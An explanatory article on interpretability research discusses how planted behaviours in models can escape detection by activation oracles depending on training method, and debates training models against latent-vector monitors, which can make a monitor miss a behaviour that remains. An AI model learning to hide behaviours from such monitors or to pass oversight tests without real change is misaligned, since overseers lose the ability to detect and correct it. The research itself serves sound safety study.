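The table shows the OLMo models that mention submarines. The logit-lens score is the average probability the lens gives to words related to the behaviour when applied to the difference between the altered and original models' last-layer vectors.

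| Training method | Shows the behaviour | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Later preference training, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Later preference training alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Later example conversations, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Later example conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is 20 times the lowest, and the model with the lowest score shows the behaviour slightly more often than the others. The ranking of methods changed between behaviours, tools and base models, although the integrated models were nearly always among the hardest for activation oracles and steering. Changing the source of the training data also affected the results. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier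 to find in two, and made little difference in four.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 student models to imitate the outputs of teacher models that already had a behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on the students, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly, even though the behaviour was about equally common in both groups. One possible reason is that the original training data had an unnatural style that left traces in the latent vectors, while the students were trained only on the teachers' more ordinary answers.

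Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one group tested, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps. But the models were small and the behaviours harmless, and two models that show a behaviour equally often can still differ in other ways. The results are a reason to be cautious about any demonstration in which researchers train a concept into a network and then find it there. A tool that finds the concept may be detecting traces of the training method, and could miss the same concept in a model that learned it another way.

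### What different tests can establish

| Test | What a good result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation score | A description predicts where a unit activates | Whether the network learned or uses the property |
| Human prediction study | An explanation helps people predict activations or behaviour | Cases harder or rarer than those in the study |
| Ablation or editing | Part of a representation affects the output | What that part means, and whether copies exist elsewhere |
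| Held-out data | A pattern extends beyond the examples used to find it | Inputs unlike any in the test |

Human studies come closest to measuring understanding, but their results depend heavily on the task. In the photograph experiments described earlier, accuracy fell sharply when the test images were slightly less extreme.

Editing can establish a cause, but the edit may create the structure it appears to reveal. Oskin installed a direction for "king" in one half of a logical unit and a direction for "France" in the other. The unit then responded with a strength of up to 0.35 when both were present and stayed at zero otherwise. This shows that the architecture can store a readable "king and France" detector in one unit, but not that the model builds such detectors by itself. The ablations suggest that it often spreads abstract concepts over many units.

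Held-out data can make each of the other tests stricter. Researchers can write down a description, predict how an ablation will change the model's output on new kinds of text, and only then run the model. In a similar test, researchers used the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model to correctly predict errors on long lists. But a score that uses the same formula as the training loss can rise even on new data without anyone understanding the network better.

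### Training on interpretability signals

Keeping tests separate from training matters most when developers use interpretability tools to change a model's behaviour. Training a model against a monitor of its latent vectors can make the monitor worse at detecting a behaviour without removing that behaviour.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Thomas McGrath from February 2026, makes the case for doing this anyway. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, without seeing what each example teaches. McGrath gives the example of a text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. Training on it makes the model better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the update down by giving each sparse autoencoder direction a score:

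sᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ · (wᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the direction's activation, wᵢ is the direction and g is the gradient in the residual stream. If fᵢ = 2, wᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0.5), then wᵢ · g = 1 and one token contributes 2 × 1 = 2. Labels on the directions would let a developer keep the maths and reject the pirate style. McGrath argues that this feedback carries far more information than a single reward, and could stop a model from picking up unintended lessons that nobody noticed in the data.

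The proposal relies on the labels being right, and Heap and colleagues' results show why a good automated score isn't enough to establish that. McGrath also accepts that the simplest version, removing the part of the gradient along the pirate directions, fails because the model learns the style in another way. His principle is to avoid working against what the model learns from the data. In one experiment, Goodfire rewarded a model for avoiding made-up facts, using a probe that read a frozen copy of the model instead of the model in training. McGrath reports that this reduced made-up facts over billions of tokens of training and that the probe still worked on the trained model. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the company developing the method and covers only one behaviour.

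Critics doubt that such results will last. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it, though its author is unsure whether selecting parts of the gradient avoids the problem. Some researchers also want to use interpretability as a final check on finished models. Even if the training works, a tool that helped to shape a model can no longer provide an independent check.

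Others defend the research without endorsing its use. Nanda's *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026) says he doesn't know whether using these methods in leading models would be good overall, but that it would be a mistake not to find out. He also thought the methods posed no immediate risk because they would be too awkward to fit into leading companies' training systems. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with the critics about the straightforward version for language models, but still supports studying the idea because human brains seem to do something similar. For example, merely believing that a distant friend is happy can feel rewarding.

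As a safeguard, McGrath proposes training with some tools and testing with others. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a test before release can use slower ones, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. He describes this as hypothetical and notes that tools relying on the same assumptions about latent representations may fail together. The tools kept for testing also have to work well by themselves, but activation oracles missed the planted behaviour in more than half of the attempts on Szablewski and colleagues' models.

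Developers can also make a held-out test less reliable without putting it in the loss, by retraining until a model passes. Suppose a test passes a bad model 30% of the time, and a developer retrains after every failure without fixing the problem. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the first five models passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The developer would need to limit how often the test influences training, or keep another test for the model that finally passes.
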